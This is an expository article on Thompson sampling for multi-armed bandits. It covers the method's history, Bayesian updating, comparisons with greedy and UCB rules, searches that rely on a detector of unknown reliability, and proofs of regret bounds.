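# Thompson sampling, and its use with detectors of unknown reliability

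## What problem does Thompson sampling solve, and what does an unreliable detector add?

Thompson sampling is a rule for choosing repeatedly among options whose merits the chooser does not know. Before each choice, the chooser draws one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, takes the option that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and then updates the beliefs using the result. William R. Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale University, proposed the idea in 1933 for allocating patients to treatments. Since about 2010, internet companies have used it widely, for instance to decide which advertisement to show. The same rule can guide a search for something hidden, but the searcher often has to rely on a detector that makes mistakes, possibly at an unknown rate.

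### Using what works and trying what might

Suppose a hospital has two treatments for the same illness and patients arrive one at a time. Treatment A cures 45 per cent of patients and treatment B cures 30 per cent, but the doctor knows neither figure. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) used these rates for a simulated trial in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*.

A doctor who always prescribes the treatment with the better record so far can get stuck on the worse one. If the first three patients on A fail to recover, which happens about one time in six even though A is the better treatment, the doctor switches to B. Once one patient on B recovers, B's recovery rate stays above zero while A's remains at zero, so the doctor never prescribes A again. More patients do not correct the mistake, because they all receive B and provide no information about A.

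In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated this kind of "greedy" policy ten thousand times, for a thousand rounds each, on three options with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In some runs the policy never settled on the best option. Two early successes with the worst option could be enough to keep the policy on it, because the estimates for the untried options stayed at their starting value of 0.5.

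The opposite policy is to assign patients to A and B in equal numbers until the trial ends. That avoids the trap, but half of the patients receive the inferior treatment, however clear the evidence becomes. Exploitation means using the option that looks best, and exploration means trying a less familiar one. A sensible policy needs both, and the hard part is deciding how much to explore and which options to try.

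Another case from the tutorial shows why it matters where a policy explores. One option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 attempts, another 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in five. The second and third have the same observed success rate, 40 per cent. But after 1,000 attempts there is almost no chance that the second option's true success rate is above 60 per cent, whereas after five attempts the third option's could easily be. The policy should therefore explore the third option. A policy that explores at random gives just as many trials to the second, which is almost certainly worse than the first.

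### Arms, rewards and regret

This is called a multi-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. Each option is an arm, and choosing an arm yields a reward, such as 1 for a recovery and 0 for no recovery. Each arm's average reward is fixed but unknown. Neither Thompson nor the mathematician Herbert Robbins, who formulated the problem anew in 1952, used these terms. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, dates the first printed use of "two-armed bandit" to 1956.

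The usual measure of a policy is its regret: the total reward that it loses, on average, compared with always choosing the best arm. Write μ* for the average reward of the best arm, and μ(aₜ) for the average reward of the arm chosen in round t. Over n rounds the regret is

R(n) = E[(μ* − μ(a₁)) + (μ* − μ(a₂)) + … + (μ* − μ(aₙ))],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance can affect, including which arms the policy ends up choosing. In the hospital, each patient on A adds nothing to the regret and each patient on B adds 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. With 1,000 patients, an even split costs 500 × 0.15 = 75 recoveries. A doctor stuck on B after three unlucky patients loses about 150.

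Regret is calculated from the arms' true averages, not the luck of particular patients, so the doctor, who doesn't know those averages, can't calculate it. Researchers use it to compare policies in simulations and proofs. Some papers, such as *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025), also average over the cure rates the doctor thought possible at the outset, so a policy has to do well across all of them and not just for one pair.

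Qu and colleagues credit the notion of regret to a 1985 paper by Tze Leung Lai and Robbins, and trace the underlying tension to Robbins's 1952 paper. Robbins observed that a policy that aims for the highest long-run average must keep trying every arm forever, or it risks missing the best one. But each trial of a worse arm adds to the regret. The solution is to explore less and less often without ever stopping, so that the loss per round shrinks towards zero even as the total loss slowly grows. An even split doesn't achieve this, because it loses another 75 recoveries with every further thousand patients.

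### Bayes' rule

To explore where it is worthwhile, the doctor needs a way to say how uncertain each cure rate still is. Bayes' rule supplies it. The doctor starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before the observations, and ends with a posterior, the probability for each hypothesis after them. For a hypothesis H and an observation x,

P(H given x) = P(x given H) × P(H) / P(x).

A hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it made the observation likely. Dividing by P(x), the overall probability of the observation, makes the updated probabilities add up to 1.

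Suppose the doctor thinks treatment A is equally likely to cure 45 per cent or 30 per cent of patients. If the first patient recovers, multiplying each prior probability by the chance of recovery gives 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 for the 45 per cent hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 for the 30 per cent hypothesis. Dividing each by their sum, 0.375, gives posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the first patient had not recovered, the probability of the 45 per cent hypothesis would have fallen to 0.44. If none of the first three had recovered, it would have fallen only to about 0.33. A greedy doctor who gives up on A after three failures is therefore abandoning a treatment that still has about a one in three chance of curing 45 per cent of patients.

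The prior matters most when data are few. In *Celebrating 70*, an interview by Stangl, Inoue and Irony (2012), the statistician Don Berry recalled a question from graduate school: with three sons already and a fourth child on the way, what was the chance of another boy? A colleague showed him that the answer is 4/5 if one starts by treating every possible chance of a boy as equally likely. The record alone, three boys out of three, would absurdly suggest certainty. Berry later built a prior from records of real families and got about 56 per cent. Both calculations used the same three births, so the difference came from the starting beliefs.

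### From 1933 to the web

Thompson wanted doctors to act on evidence as it came in, rather than follow the standard practice of collecting a large number of observations before acting. This would spare patients who would otherwise be "sacrificed to the inferior treatment". Thompson proposed calculating the probability that one treatment is better than the other, given the results so far, and giving that treatment to a fraction of the next patients equal to that probability.

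The calculation was laborious by hand, and two years later Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, described a machine that avoided it. Thompson bent the lid of a cardboard box into a triangle and put in ball bearings, some of them dulled with copper sulphate. After a shake, the order of the bright and dull balls determined the treatment, with exactly the right probability. One test compared an imaginary treatment that always failed with one that failed half the time. Over four runs of 40 trials, the box assigned the worse treatment 5, 9, 7 and 5 times, where an even split would have assigned it 20 times. The task was harder when the failure rates were closer. With rates of three quarters and one half, the worse treatment received 23 of 100 trials in one run and 14 of 100 in another.

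Hardly anyone took up the idea, and Robbins was apparently unaware of it in 1952. The problem was notoriously hard, and the mathematician Peter Whittle recalled a wartime suggestion that the Allies drop it over Germany to waste the time of the enemy's best minds. Many who worked on the problem wanted the exactly optimal policy, which a computer can find by working backwards from the last patient, but this takes a lot of computing resources. In 1964 one researcher tabulated the policy for 25 patients. Jacko later computed it for up to 1,440 patients, with two treatments, on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. The resources needed grow steeply as treatments are added.

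Several people rediscovered Thompson's rule independently in the meantime, and Berry adapted it for cancer trials after moving to the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in 1999. The wider revival came with a 2010 paper by Steven Scott and the 2011 paper *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, in which Chapelle and Li tested the rule on advertising and news recommendation at Yahoo. They called it "surprisingly unpopular" and guessed that this was because it had little theory behind it. They knew of only two papers that had tried to analyse it, and both had shown only that it eventually converges on the best option. Within a few years Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, among others, were using it.

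The idea began in medicine, where opinion is still divided. In *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) note that it is popular in machine learning but rare in trials, and quote one statistician whose advice to anyone offered such a design is "Just Say No". They also name trials that used it, including the breast cancer study I-SPY 2. Sokolova and colleagues report that nine of that study's 23 treatment arms have gone on to late-stage testing.

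### When the evidence comes from a detector

In all of these uses, the decision-maker sees the outcome that matters, such as whether a patient recovers or a visitor clicks. The outcome depends on chance, but the record of it is close to correct. In a search, the decision-maker often sees only a report that may be wrong. Suppose a rescue team is looking for a missing hiker who is equally likely to be in any of ten areas. The team flies a drone with a thermal camera over one area, and software reports either "person" or "nothing". A warm rock can set off a false "person" report, and trees can hide the hiker.

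Two numbers describe such a detector. The detection probability is the chance that it reports a target when one is present, and the false-alarm probability is the chance that it reports a target when none is present. For a detector with a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.2, the four possibilities are:

| | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a target | 0.9 (detection) | 0.2 (false alarm) |
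| Detector reports nothing | 0.1 (miss) | 0.8 (correct silence) |

Each column adds up to 1. The rows need not, because the columns describe different situations.

The detector's discrimination, J, is the difference between the two numbers, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A perfect detector has J = 1. A detector with J = 0 reports a target equally often whether or not one is there, so its reports are uninformative even if it detects 90 per cent of targets. A negative J means that a report of a target is evidence against one. When a detector is equally likely to err whether or not a target is there, its accuracy, the chance that a report is right, is enough to describe it. An accuracy of 0.85, for example, means a detection probability of 0.85 and a false-alarm probability of 0.15, which again makes J = 0.7.

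The detector in the table has no single accuracy in this sense, because its false-alarm rate is twice its miss rate. Its overall error rate depends on the share of surveyed areas that contain a target. The error rate is 0.15 if half of them do, and 0.19 if one in ten does, as in the hiker's case.

Suppose the team knows both numbers, the hiker has a 0.1 chance of being in the first area, and the software reports a person there. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one third. It is still far from certain because nine areas in ten are empty and empty areas produce false alarms.

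Now suppose the team does not know how reliable the camera is in this terrain. The detection probability is still 0.9, but the team thinks the false-alarm probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. The same report now changes the team's estimates of both where the hiker is and how reliable the camera is. The chance that the hiker is in the area rises only from 0.1 to 0.2. The chance that the camera has the higher false-alarm probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7, because such a camera was more likely to produce the report. A report of "nothing" would have lowered these chances to about 0.02 and 0.34.

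The report also links the two unknowns. If the hiker turns out to be in the area, the report was a detection and carries no information about false alarms, so the odds on the camera go back to even. If the area turns out to be empty, the probability that the camera is the poor one rises to 0.75. Tracking the hiker and the camera separately would lose this link, so the team has to keep a joint posterior, a single probability distribution over the hiker's location and the camera's reliability.

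An unreliable detector also changes the purpose of exploration. The hospital explores only to learn which treatment is better, but the rescue team might benefit from flying the drone over a car park it knows is empty, to see how often the software falsely reports a person.

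## How does Thompson sampling decide what to do next?

In the simplest case every outcome is a success or a failure, and the decision-maker sees it correctly. The decision-maker holds a probability distribution for each arm's success rate, starting from a prior. In every round, the decision-maker

1. draws one success rate at random from each arm's distribution,
2. plays the arm with the highest draw,
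3. sees whether the result is a success or a failure, and
4. updates the distribution of that arm by Bayes' rule.

The distributions of the other arms don't change. Draws for an arm with a long record fall close to its observed success rate. Draws for an arm with a short record vary widely, so the arm sometimes gets the highest draw even if its record looks worse.

### The Beta distribution

For success rates, the usual choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, determine the shape. The height of the curve at a success rate θ is proportional to

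θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1).

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally likely. The mean of Beta(α, β) is α / (α + β), and the curve gets narrower as α + β grows.

The Beta distribution is convenient because updating it by Bayes' rule only requires counting. A success multiplies the height of the curve at each success rate θ by θ, the probability of a success at that rate, which adds 1 to α. A failure multiplies the height by 1 − θ, which adds 1 to β. Starting from the uniform prior, α is the number of successes plus one and β is the number of failures plus one, so the decision-maker needs to store only those two numbers for each arm.

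A prior can represent past experience in the same form. In an example about banner advertisements, Russo and colleagues choose a Beta(1, 100) prior to match the click rates of similar earlier advertisements. This is equivalent to starting from the uniform prior and adding 99 imaginary visitors who did not click, and it gives less than a 1 per cent chance that the new advertisement's click rate is above 5 per cent.

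### Two treatments, twelve patients

Suppose that in a new trial, six of the ten patients on treatment A and one of the two on treatment B have recovered. With uniform priors, the doctor's posterior is Beta(7, 5) for A and Beta(2, 2) for B. The mean is 7/12, or about 0.58, for A and 0.5 for B. But B's posterior is much wider, with a standard deviation of 0.22 compared with 0.14 for A.

The doctor gives the next patient B if B's draw is higher than A's. B's draw falls below x with probability 3x² − 2x³. The chance that A's draw is higher is the average of this expression over A's possible draws. Under A's Beta(7, 5) distribution, the average of x² is 14/39 and the average of x³ is 3/13, so A's draw is higher with probability 3 × 14/39 − 2 × 3/13 = 8/13. The doctor therefore chooses B with probability 5/13, or about 38 per cent.

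The next result changes that probability, by an amount that depends on which treatment the patient receives:

| Next patient | Chance of choosing B afterwards |
|---|---|
| Receives B and recovers | 7/13 (54 per cent) |
| Receives B and does not recover | 3/13 (23 per cent) |
| Receives A and recovers | 31/91 (34 per cent) |
| Receives A and does not recover | 29/65 (45 per cent) |

One patient on B shifts the odds far more than one patient on A, because the doctor knows less about B. The doctor currently considers the two possible results for B equally likely, and 7/13 and 3/13 average to the original 5/13. The doctor therefore has no reason to expect the result to favour either treatment.

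A greedy doctor gives the next patient A, because A's estimated cure rate is 0.58 and B's is 0.5, and keeps doing so until A's estimate drops below 0.5. If A's true cure rate is 0.6, there is about a 70 per cent chance that this never happens and no further patient receives B, even if B would cure nine in ten.

### Why the odds of choosing an arm match the odds that it is best

The two Beta distributions describe the doctor's beliefs about the two cure rates. Under these beliefs, the probability that B is the better treatment is the probability that a rate drawn at random from B's distribution exceeds one drawn from A's. Thompson sampling draws one rate from each distribution and chooses the treatment with the higher rate. The doctor therefore chooses B with probability 5/13, which is also the probability, given the data, that B is better. For this reason, the method is also called probability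 matching.

Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, developed ways to calculate this probability from small samples. Random draws make the calculation unnecessary. A doctor with ten treatments makes one draw for each and picks the treatment with the highest draw, so each treatment gets patients in proportion to the probability that it is best.

Thompson sampling chooses each arm with a probability equal to the doctor's belief that it is best, so these probabilities are only as good as the prior and the data. It never tries an arm that the doctor believes has no chance of being best, even if a trial would be very informative, which matters when information has a cost.

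If one option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 attempts, a second in 400 of 1,000 and a third in two of five, Thompson sampling picks the first about 82 per cent of the time, the little-tried third about 18 per cent, and the second almost never.

Russo and colleagues warn against a common misreading, in which the decision-maker draws a possible outcome for each arm instead of a possible success rate. Suppose the doctor knows for certain that one treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and another cures 40 per cent. If the doctor imagined one patient on each treatment, chose the treatment that did better and broke ties at random, they would keep picking the worse treatment 40 per cent of the time. Under Thompson sampling, the draws would equal the known rates, so the doctor would always pick the better treatment.

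### Why exploration fades without a schedule

As results accumulate, the curves narrow and overlap less, so the weaker arm's draw is less often the highest. Suppose the new trial grows tenfold while the observed recovery rates stay the same. With 60 recoveries in 100 patients on A and 10 in 20 on B, the doctor chooses B about 20 per cent of the time. With 600 in 1,000 on A and 100 in 200 on B, the doctor chooses B about half a per cent of the time. Nobody has to decide in advance when to stop exploring, because the doctor explores only as long as there is real doubt about which treatment is best.

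Exploration can also increase again. The unlucky doctor's first three patients on the better treatment did not recover, and the first patient on the worse one did. With uniform priors the posteriors are Beta(1, 4) and Beta(2, 1), so the doctor chooses the better treatment with probability 1/15. As more patients receive the worse treatment, the doctor learns that it cures only about 30 per cent, and the chance of going back to the better one rises towards 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. A few recoveries on the better treatment are then enough to undo the bad start.

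Letting exploration fade like this is right only if success rates stay fixed. If they change over time, the doctor should never stop exploring entirely, and the method needs some way to discount old results.

### Fixed-rate exploration and confidence bounds

A simple way to improve on greedy choice is to add a fixed amount of randomness. Under the "epsilon-greedy" rule, the doctor might choose a treatment at random for one patient in ten and the best-looking treatment for the rest. In the hospital where the cure rates are 45 and 30 per cent, one patient in twenty would then receive the worse treatment throughout the trial, resulting in 7.5 fewer recoveries per thousand patients.

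The doctor can reduce the exploration rate over time, but has to choose how fast. Russo and colleagues simulated a shop that decides which of six products to offer, where each product offered affects demand for the others. The best fixed exploration rate was 7 per cent. A rate of 9/(9 + t) in round t did better, and Thompson sampling did better than both. The 7 per cent and the 9 came from trying out values in the simulation, but a real shop would have to guess them.

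Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules are closer to Thompson sampling. The decision-maker calculates the highest plausible success rate for each arm, instead of drawing a rate at random, and plays the arm with the highest bound. One standard formula adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to an arm's estimated rate, where t is the round number and n is the number of times the arm has been played.

For the thirteenth patient in the new trial, the bonus is 0.72 for A and 1.60 for B. The bounds are 1.30 and 2.10, so the doctor chooses B. Both bounds are above 1, which is impossible for a cure rate, but only their order matters here. A tighter version sets each arm's bound at the rate that the arm has only a 1 in t chance of exceeding, according to the posterior. Those bounds are 0.78 for A and 0.83 for B, so the doctor again chooses B. Thompson sampling would choose B only 38 per cent of the time.

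Both methods keep trying every arm that could plausibly be best and gradually drop the rest. The main practical difference is that Thompson sampling needs a prior, while a UCB rule needs someone to choose a bound, and a bound that is too generous causes a lot of wasted exploration.

The randomness in Thompson sampling helps the player avoid always choosing the worse arm, as an example from Russo and colleagues shows. One arm is known to succeed half the time, and the other succeeds either three quarters or one quarter of the time. Suppose the player's choice depends only on current beliefs, with no randomness. If the starting beliefs lead to the known arm, the player learns nothing from the result, so the beliefs stay the same and the player chooses that arm forever, even if the other is better. If the player chooses the uncertain arm whatever the beliefs are, the player keeps choosing it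 even when it is worse. In both cases the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

A player who uses Thompson sampling picks the uncertain arm with a probability equal to the chance that it is better, and so eventually finds out whether it is. UCB does this without randomness. Its bonus depends on the round number as well as the beliefs, so a neglected arm's bonus keeps growing until the player tries that arm again.

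### Sampling a whole model of the world

The same steps work for problems that look nothing like a row of slot machines. The decision-maker starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world works. Each hypothesis u gives a probability q(y given x, u) for every outcome y of every action x. In each round the decision-maker draws one complete hypothesis from the posterior p, takes the action with the highest expected reward if that hypothesis is true, observes the outcome, and updates the probability of every hypothesis:

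new p(u) = p(u) × q(y given x, u) / [sum over all hypotheses v of p(v) × q(y given x, v)].

A greedy decision-maker would do the same but use an average of the hypotheses instead of drawing one at random. For the rescue team, each hypothesis combines one of ten areas with one of two possible false-alarm probabilities, such as "the hiker is in area 3 and the false-alarm probability is 0.6", so there are twenty hypotheses.

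A decision-maker that thinks in terms of whole hypotheses can learn about many actions from one observation. Russo and colleagues use the example of a commuter who wants the quickest route to work but does not know how long each stretch of road takes on average. Their simulated network has 184,756 possible routes, so a commuter who treated each route as a separate arm could not try them all in a lifetime. But the network has only 220 stretches of road, and each route uses 20 of them. Half of all routes start with the same stretch, so the commuter learns something about 92,378 routes from one slow morning there.

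Each morning the commuter draws a plausible average time for every stretch, then finds the route that would be quickest if those times were right. Dijkstra's algorithm finds this route efficiently, without comparing all the routes. After the trip, the commuter updates the beliefs about the 20 stretches just driven. In ten thousand simulations, Thompson sampling quickly came close to the best possible route, but the greedy commuter did not. Exploring random routes at a fixed rate led to much slower learning, because a random route is usually not worth testing.

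With a more accurate model, the commuter can learn more from a single trip. In a second version, Russo and colleagues gave the delays shared causes, with some events slowing the whole network on a given day and others slowing only half of it. A commuter whose model included these shared causes did substantially better than one who treated every delay as separate. If all 20 stretches are slow on the same morning, the first commuter mostly blames the weather, while the second concludes that 20 roads are slower than they seemed.

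Whole-model sampling also avoids a problem that confidence bounds have when an action consists of many parts. Suppose a website shows each visitor a list of items. The visitor reads from the top and clicks on the first attractive one, or leaves without clicking. A click on the third item shows that the first two did not appeal to this visitor, and says nothing about the items below. Russo and colleagues simulated 20,000 visitors on each of 1,000 randomly generated problems, and counted the clicks lost compared with always showing the best list:

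| Rule | 100 of 1,000 items shown | 10 of 50 items shown |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 72 | 183 |
| Greedy | 135 | 334 |
| UCB, standard bonus | 1,223 | 711 |
| UCB, best bonus found by simulation | 115 | 160 |

The standard UCB rule values a list as if every item on it were as attractive as it could plausibly be. The site is very unlikely to have underestimated all 100 items at once, so the rule is far too optimistic about lists of little-known items. Under Thompson sampling, some draws are high and others low, so the value of the whole list varies by a more realistic amount.

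Cutting the bonus to a twentieth of its standard size removed most of UCB's loss on the large problem, and with a tenth of the standard bonus UCB beat Thompson sampling on the small problem. But the bonus was tuned to the exact problem and number of visitors. Thompson sampling also had an advantage because it started from the correct prior. With a uniform prior, its loss on the large problem rose from 72 to 82, still below the greedy rule's 102.

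Thompson sampling is not optimal in any of these problems. When the arms are independent and rewards count for less the later they come, a method called the Gittins index gives the exact optimum, but it takes much more calculation. When one action gives information about others, as in the commuter's case, the Gittins index no longer applies, and the exact optimum is usually infeasible to compute.

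### When to keep the same hypothesis

The commuter draws one set of travel times each morning and follows the resulting route all the way to work. Drawing new times at every junction, though it also seems to be Thompson sampling, can ruin the exploration, because a commuter who sets out to test an unfamiliar route might change plans at the next junction and never reach the stretch worth testing.

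Russo and colleagues illustrate this with a walker who starts in the middle of a row of positions. There is a reward at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right, and the positions in between offer no reward and no clue. Suppose each end is ten steps away and each attempt lasts ten steps. If the walker draws a new hypothesis before every step, the odds stay even, so each step is equally likely to go left or right. The walker reaches an end only if all ten steps go in the same direction, which happens once in 512 attempts on average, and each extra step to the ends doubles that number.

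If the walker instead draws "left" or "right" once and keeps that hypothesis for the whole attempt, the first attempt is certain to reach an end. The walker then knows where the reward is, whichever end it reached. This also saves computation, because the walker plans once per attempt instead of at every step.

The row is an extreme case, because the walker learns nothing until the end. In another experiment on the row, the walker began with vague beliefs about the rewards and about where each step would lead. Drawing a new hypothesis at every step then worked better than before, but still did worse than drawing one per attempt, and the gap widened as the row got longer.

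## How much does Thompson sampling lose while it learns?

When the arms' average rewards stay fixed, the regret of Thompson sampling grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 1,000 rounds to 10,000 adds about as much regret as going from 10,000 to 100,000. No policy that performs well for every set of averages can do better than logarithmic growth in the long run. When each reward is either a success or a failure, Thompson sampling also achieves the smallest possible multiple of the logarithm, as researchers proved in 2012.

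### The least that any policy can lose

Suppose a player has 10,000 rounds and two arms, one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 50 per cent. Each play of the worse arm yields 0.1 fewer successes on average, so splitting the rounds evenly loses 500 successes. The player has to try the worse arm often enough to be sure it is worse.

How often that is depends on how quickly the results reveal the difference. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two success rates p and q it is

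D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Here p is the worse arm's rate, 0.5, and q is the best arm's rate, 0.6. A success on the worse arm has probability 0.5 at its true rate but would have probability 0.6 if the arm were as good as the best one, so it is slight evidence in the arm's favour and contributes ln(0.5/0.6), or −0.182. A failure is evidence against the arm and contributes ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.223. The two results are equally common, so each play contributes about 0.0204 on average. If this average, the divergence, were zero, no number of plays would distinguish the two rates.

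Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that in the long run a good policy must play each worse arm a at least about

ln T / D(μₐ, μ*)

times, where T is the number of rounds, μₐ is the arm's average reward and μ* is the best arm's. With 10,000 rounds, ln T is 9.21, so the player must play the worse arm about 451 times and lose about 45 successes. With 100,000 rounds, the numbers rise only to 564 and 56. The same calculation for other pairs of arms gives:

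| Success rates | Divergence | Plays of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.0204 | 451 | 45 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.0444 | 207 | 21 |
| 0.45 and 0.30 | 0.0472 | 195 | 29 |
| 0.25 and 0.20 | 0.0070 | 1,315 | 66 |

A gap of 0.1 is easier to detect near the top of the scale, where results vary less. Smaller gaps lead to a larger total loss, even though each mistake loses less, because the player needs many more plays to detect them.

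The bound applies to policies whose regret, whatever the success rates are, grows more slowly than any positive power of T, such as √T or T^0.1. Without this condition the bound would be false, because a player who always plays the first arm loses nothing if that arm is the best. The condition excludes this player, whose loss grows in proportion to T if another arm is better.

The logarithm comes from comparing two situations. In the actual one, the second arm succeeds half the time. In an imagined one, it succeeds slightly more than 60 per cent of the time, making it the best arm. Only plays of the second arm help distinguish the two. After n plays, a typical record is about e^(0.0204 × n) times as likely in the actual situation as in the imagined one. After 200 plays, that factor is 59. A player who gave up on the second arm at that point would also do so roughly one time in 59 if it were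 the best arm, and would then miss out on it for almost all 10,000 rounds. To keep this loss small, the player has to reduce the chance of it to about one in T. For T = 10,000, that takes about 451 plays of the second arm.

The bound describes the limit of very many rounds, so 451 is an approximation, and a policy's regret over 10,000 rounds can sometimes be lower. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, simulated ten arms over 20,000 rounds, the best succeeding 10 per cent of the time and the others between 1 and 5 per cent. The Lai–Robbins formula gives a regret of about 173 for this problem. Several policies had regret close to the formula's curve and sometimes below it, and Thompson sampling had the lowest average regret.

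### Matching the limit

The first proof of logarithmic regret for Thompson sampling came from Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*. They assumed independent arms with fixed averages and rewards between 0 and 1, and started the player from uniform priors. With two arms whose averages differ by Δ, the regret is at most a constant multiple of

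ln T / Δ + 1/Δ³.

The guarantee holds for every pair of averages. The algorithm uses the uniform prior only to make choices, and the guarantee doesn't assume that the success rates were drawn from it.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Agrawal and Goyal added a step. If an arm gives a reward of 0.7, the player records a success with probability 0.7 and a failure otherwise. The recorded successes have the same average as the rewards, so the proof still applies. This step discards information, though, so an arm that always gives 0.5 becomes as hard to judge as one that succeeds half the time.

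With more than two arms, their bound was much looser. If nine worse arms each trail the best by 0.1, the bound grows as 810,000 × ln T, times a further constant. For the same arms, the Lai–Robbins limit is about 44 × ln T if the best arm succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

Kaufmann and colleagues closed this gap for success-or-failure rewards. Still starting from uniform priors, they proved that for any ε > 0, however small, the regret is at most

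(1 + ε) × [sum over the worse arms of Δₐ × (ln T + ln ln T) / D(μₐ, μ*)] + C,

where Δₐ is the amount by which arm a trails the best arm, and C depends on ε and the success rates but not on T. As T grows, ln ln T and C become negligible beside ln T, so the regret approaches the Lai–Robbins limit. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, reached the same limit with a simpler proof.

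With two arms, a standard UCB rule with the bonus √(2 ln t / n) has a regret of at most about 8 × ln T / Δ. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 over 10,000 rounds, this bound is 737, sixteen times the Lai–Robbins figure and more than an even split would lose. The rule does better than that in practice, because the 8 comes from the method of proof. Like Thompson sampling, other UCB rules that use the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the posterior reach the Lai–Robbins limit. Thompson sampling is simpler to run than they are, because it needs only one random draw per arm.

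### When the arms are almost equal

The logarithmic formula fails when the gap between the arms is tiny. If the arms succeed 50 and 49 per cent of the time, it gives about 46,000 plays of the worse arm in a game of 10,000 rounds, and a regret of 460. Choosing the worse arm every time would give a regret of only 100.

Regret is largest at an intermediate gap. For success rates near one half, the divergence is about 2Δ², so the formula gives a regret of ln T / (2Δ). Regret also can't exceed Δ × T, the loss from playing the worse arm in every round. The two expressions are equal when Δ = √(ln T / (2T)). For 10,000 rounds, that is a gap of about 0.021 and a regret of about 215. With K arms, the same reasoning gives a regret of about √(K × T × ln T / 2).

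Agrawal and Goyal proved in their second paper that the regret of Thompson sampling is at most a constant times √(K × T × ln T), with the same constant for all success rates. This is called a worst-case or problem-independent bound. Chapelle and Li had asked whether Thompson sampling had such a bound close to the best possible. Earlier results implied only a bound that grows as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T.

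No policy can improve on order √(K × T) in the worst case, so Thompson sampling is at most a factor of √(ln T) away from the best possible, or about 3 for 10,000 rounds. The smaller of the two guarantees is the more useful one. That is the logarithmic guarantee when one arm is clearly best, and the worst-case guarantee when the arms are hard to tell apart.

### Why an unlucky start does no lasting harm

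The hard part of these proofs is showing that a good arm recovers from early failures. Unlike UCB rules, Thompson sampling has no bonus that grows for neglected arms, so the proofs have to rely on the arm being chosen again by chance.

In the hospital example, the doctor's first three patients on A, the treatment that cures 45 per cent, did not recover. Agrawal and Goyal's argument starts when the doctor has used B so often that its draws are all close to 0.3. The doctor then uses A whenever A's draw exceeds about 0.3, which happens 24 per cent of the time.

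That probability stays the same until the doctor next uses A, so on average about 3.2 more patients (1/0.24 − 1) receive B before then.

If the first ten patients on A all fail to recover, the chance that A's draw exceeds 0.3 falls to 2 per cent, and the wait rises to about 50 patients. But such a start happens only once in 395 trials, so it adds about an eighth of a patient to the average wait. Each additional failure makes the wait about 1.4 times as long but the start 0.55 times as likely, so longer runs of failures add less and less to the average wait.

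Once A has a long record, its draws nearly always exceed 0.3 and the waits disappear. The total wait stays bounded however long the trial lasts. The regret grows logarithmically because of the plays the doctor needs to learn how good B is.

More treatments complicate the argument, because a third treatment with a short record may get a lucky draw and be chosen over A. Agrawal and Goyal first assumed that these interruptions happen at the worst possible times, which is why their bound for many arms was so loose. Their later proof avoids the problem by comparing probabilities within a single round. Whatever the history, the chance of playing a given worse arm without an unusually high draw is at most (1 − p)/p times the chance of playing the best arm, where p is the chance that the best arm's draw exceeds a threshold between the two averages. The other arms don't affect this limit, because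 a high draw on one of them keeps both arms from being played. With p = 0.24, the ratio is 3.2, the same as the average wait above.

### Regret as the price of information

A different approach treats regret as a payment for information. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, start with the player's uncertainty about which arm is best. They measure it by the entropy

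H = −[sum over the arms of P(arm is best) × ln P(arm is best)].

The entropy is 0 if the player is certain, and at most ln K with K arms. With two arms that are equally likely to be best, it is ln 2, or 0.693. The information gained in a round is the expected fall in entropy from seeing the result. The information ratio for a round is

Γ = (expected regret in the round)² / (information gained in the round).

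*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes it as roughly the cost per bit of information about the best arm.

Suppose a player knows that one arm succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. Thompson sampling picks each arm half the time, so the expected regret in the first round is 0.05. One result reduces the entropy by 0.0051 on average. The information ratio is therefore 0.05² / 0.0051, or about 0.49.

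If the ratio never exceeds some limit Γ, a bound on the total regret follows in four steps:

1. By definition, the expected regret in a round is the square root of the ratio times the information gained.
2. It is therefore at most √Γ times the square root of the information gained.
3. For a given total of information, the sum of these square roots over T rounds is largest when every round provides the same amount. The sum is therefore at most the square root of T times the total.
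4. The total can't exceed H, because the player can't remove more uncertainty than there was at the start.

The result is

expected regret ≤ √(Γ × H × T).

Thompson sampling keeps the ratio low because it chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is best. The expected regret in a round then depends on how much the player's estimate for an arm would rise if the player learned that the arm was best. In the example, the estimate would rise from 0.55 to 0.6, and the regret is 0.05. A larger rise means more regret, but it also means that the arm's results depend more strongly on which arm is best, so the player learns more by playing it.

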